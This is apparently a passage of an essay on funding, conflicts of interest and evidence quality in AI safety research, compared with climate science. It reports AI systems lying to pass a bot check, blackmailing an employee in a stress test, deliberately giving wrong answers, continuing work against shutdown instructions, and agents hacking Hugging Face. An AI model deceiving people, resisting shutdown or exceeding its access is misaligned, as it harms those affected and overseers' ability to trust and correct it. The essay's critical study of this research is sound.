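Other scientists review climate scientists' proposals, whereas Coefficient Giving's staff usually find AI safety projects themselves and decide which to support. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a fellowship advertisement, offers junior recruits the chance to help lead grant investigations on a team that gave out more than $150 million in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund relied on twelve part-time advisers in 2026, two of them anonymous. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, takes five days on average to process small grants.

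Fast funding makes sense to donors who think the danger is close. Skipping peer review could also help people with unusual ideas, but it removes a stage at which an unsympathetic expert might object that a project assumes what it sets out to show.

The donors also have firm views. Coefficient writes that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". Its programme for founding new organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk, and in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, it seeks projects that reduce such risks. Tallinn wants speed limits and off-switches for AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and treats preventing human extinction as a moral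 priority.

A researcher who wanted to show that the danger is negligible would struggle to fit these funding calls. Such funders could therefore bias the field without anyone altering a result, as Holman and Bruner showed for drug companies. However, much of the money pays for trying to make AI safer rather than estimating how dangerous it is, and success would give people less to worry about.

Donors also differ on how much alarm they want. The organisation that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund says it doesn't want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommended grant because of the recipient's public statements. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, pays people to make online content about AI's dangers and gives priority to subjects such as humans losing control of AI.

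AI researchers depend less on any one grant than climate scientists do. Climate scientists could often earn more elsewhere, but usually only by changing subject. An AI safety researcher who loses a grant can often go to an AI company, earn more and continue the same work. That weakens the motive Curry describes but creates another, because someone hoping for a job at OpenAI has a reason not to offend it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces an earlier finding that a large majority of the computer science academics studied had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

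Both fields have international assessments. The IPCC has published climate assessments since 1990, so outsiders can compare its early projections with what happened. The International AI Safety Report first appeared in full in January 2025. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has warned of catastrophe. Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, while the experts who write the AI report have the final say over its contents.

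Before anyone looks at the research, the accusation is more plausible for AI safety than it was for climate science, because a few donors who already believe in the danger supply most of the grants, and their own staff or advisers choose who gets them.

### Companies that study their own products

The biggest difference is that AI developers carry out and publish much of the research on the dangers of their own products. Climate science has no close parallel. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately in the late 1970s, but the company kept the work to itself, and outsiders could measure the temperature without its help. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies' position to the one oil companies would be in if only they had the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate.

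*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The universities produced about two-thirds of them, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities.

Strauss and colleagues think companies have reasons to play down the risks of products already in use. They found that only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes problems such as persuasion, misinformation or medical use. But the figure for universities was 6%, so commercial motives can't explain most of the neglect.

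AI companies can also profit from alarm. Calling a model dangerously capable implies that it is very capable, which may attract customers and investors. Safety rules cost money, and large companies can afford them more easily than small ones. A company could therefore gain by warning about AI in general while keeping quiet about harm from its current product. Knowing that an AI company paid for a study isn't enough to predict whether the result will favor alarm or reassurance.

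Some businesses have a simpler interest, much like that of the Y2K consultants. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends testing and auditing AI systems. Three of its authors work for Irregular, a firm that sells those services. The conflict-of-interest statement discloses that the recommendations could expand the firm's market, so readers can take that motive into account. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* found less openness on the other side of the debate, where 5 of the 17 people who wrote an article on AI regulation had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect.

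Other people have lost jobs or risked money over their warnings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract work on problems with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to promise not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would let former employees keep their shares. Such people are more credible than a consultant selling audits, though attention and donations can partly make up for their losses.

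### The chimpanzee comparison

Russell's team could check CRU's temperature record in two days because the weather data were public. Strauss and colleagues point out that only AI companies have the records of how people use their models and what goes wrong. So an outsider can't reanalyse the data behind a claim about how ChatGPT behaves with its users.

Laboratory experiments are easier to check, since researchers often publish their code and the instructions they gave the model. Anyone with access to the same model can repeat the test. Results from a newer model are harder to interpret, because if the bad behaviour doesn't recur, the first result may have been a fluke or the developer may have fixed the fault.

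The most detailed outside criticism so far concerns "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its makers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues compared the evidence for scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement about this research faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising.

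Summerfield and colleagues work at the UK's AI Security Institute, which studies such dangers and so had no obvious reason to belittle them. They complained that scheming research relied on anecdotes, lacked proper comparisons and clear theories, and exaggerated its results. A researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for OpenAI's GPT-4 in the widely repeated story of the model hiring a worker online and lying to get past a test meant to keep bots out. In another experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and it did. The researchers presented this as a worrying ability to hide what it knows, but it could equally show that models follow instructions.

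They also suggested a way to test whether the sinister stories in these experiments matter. Suppose a researcher tells a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and the model sometimes keeps working, which sounds like a struggle for survival. The researcher could then give it equally contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If the model wavered just as often, the first result would be much less alarming.

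They think most safety researchers are sincerely worried, and they don't suspect money as the motive. But they think a small, close-knit group of worried people may see what it expects to see. As far as they could tell, none of the main papers they discussed had yet gone through peer review. They said they wanted better methods because the danger should be taken seriously.

A researcher who had worked on four of the criticised papers replied online that he was glad of the criticism and agreed with much of it. He accepted that a claim about how often models misbehave needs careful comparisons, but he thought a single case can be enough for finding out whether a safety method ever fails. He also rejected the complaint about an experiment in which models blackmailed an employee. Summerfield and colleagues had written that the researchers "admit" in supplementary material that they had steered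 the models toward blackmail. He answered that the researchers had prominently presented the experiment as a stress test.

He is right that one failure disproves a claim that a model never misbehaves, but one failure doesn't show how common failures are. Most people who read about the blackmail wanted to know how worried to be about the AI they use, and they couldn't learn that from the experiment.

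The two sides also disagreed about words such as "pretending". Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor whose performance as a gangster reveals little about what the actor is like. The researcher replied that people mostly deal with one character, the helpful assistant, so it makes sense to ask what that character wants.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026) acknowledges several of the same weaknesses and uses public sources to look for real incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A contrived laboratory scenario can't explain an incident like that, but establishing what the agents were trying to do takes an investigation. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, which Coefficient helps to fund. OpenAI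 would presumably prefer a reassuring explanation, while Redwood's donors already worry about AI. If OpenAI and Redwood agreed on what happened, funding would be a poor explanation for their conclusion.

### Forecasts, funders and a quiet outcome

Forecasts about what AI can do can already be tested. In a 2022 tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) forecast threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are now known. Four of them concerned AI's scores on tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. On average, the specialists had given the actual results a 24.6% chance, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For example, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the specialists had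 thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

Specialists and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would advance, whereas specialists who exaggerated its pace should have overestimated it. This is a small test, because a single burst of progress could explain all four misses. AI could also advance rapidly without being dangerous. The institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so these results are little help in deciding whose warnings to believe.

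Findings are easier to compare by funder in AI research than in climate science, because companies, philanthropists and governments all pay for AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 papers to their funders, but it measured how often the papers were cited, not whether their findings were alarming. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language technology, cites evidence from medicine and nutrition that funding skews results. A comparison of AI findings would have to record which result each funder would have preferred, since two AI companies may want opposite results.

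Comparing those who took precautions with those who didn't could work for limited harms. If some companies gave their AI agents unrestricted internet access and others didn't, the first group should have more accidents. But this comparison would be useless for a catastrophe that affected everyone, and one company's safeguards may also protect its rivals' customers, as Y2K repairs did when others borrowed them.

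The prevention paradox will make even precise warnings hard to judge. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that he feared a swarm of agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months without the necessary guardrails. If this hasn't happened by September 2027, Amodei can credit the guardrails and Sacks can call the warning a scare, since the outcome would be consistent with both explanations.
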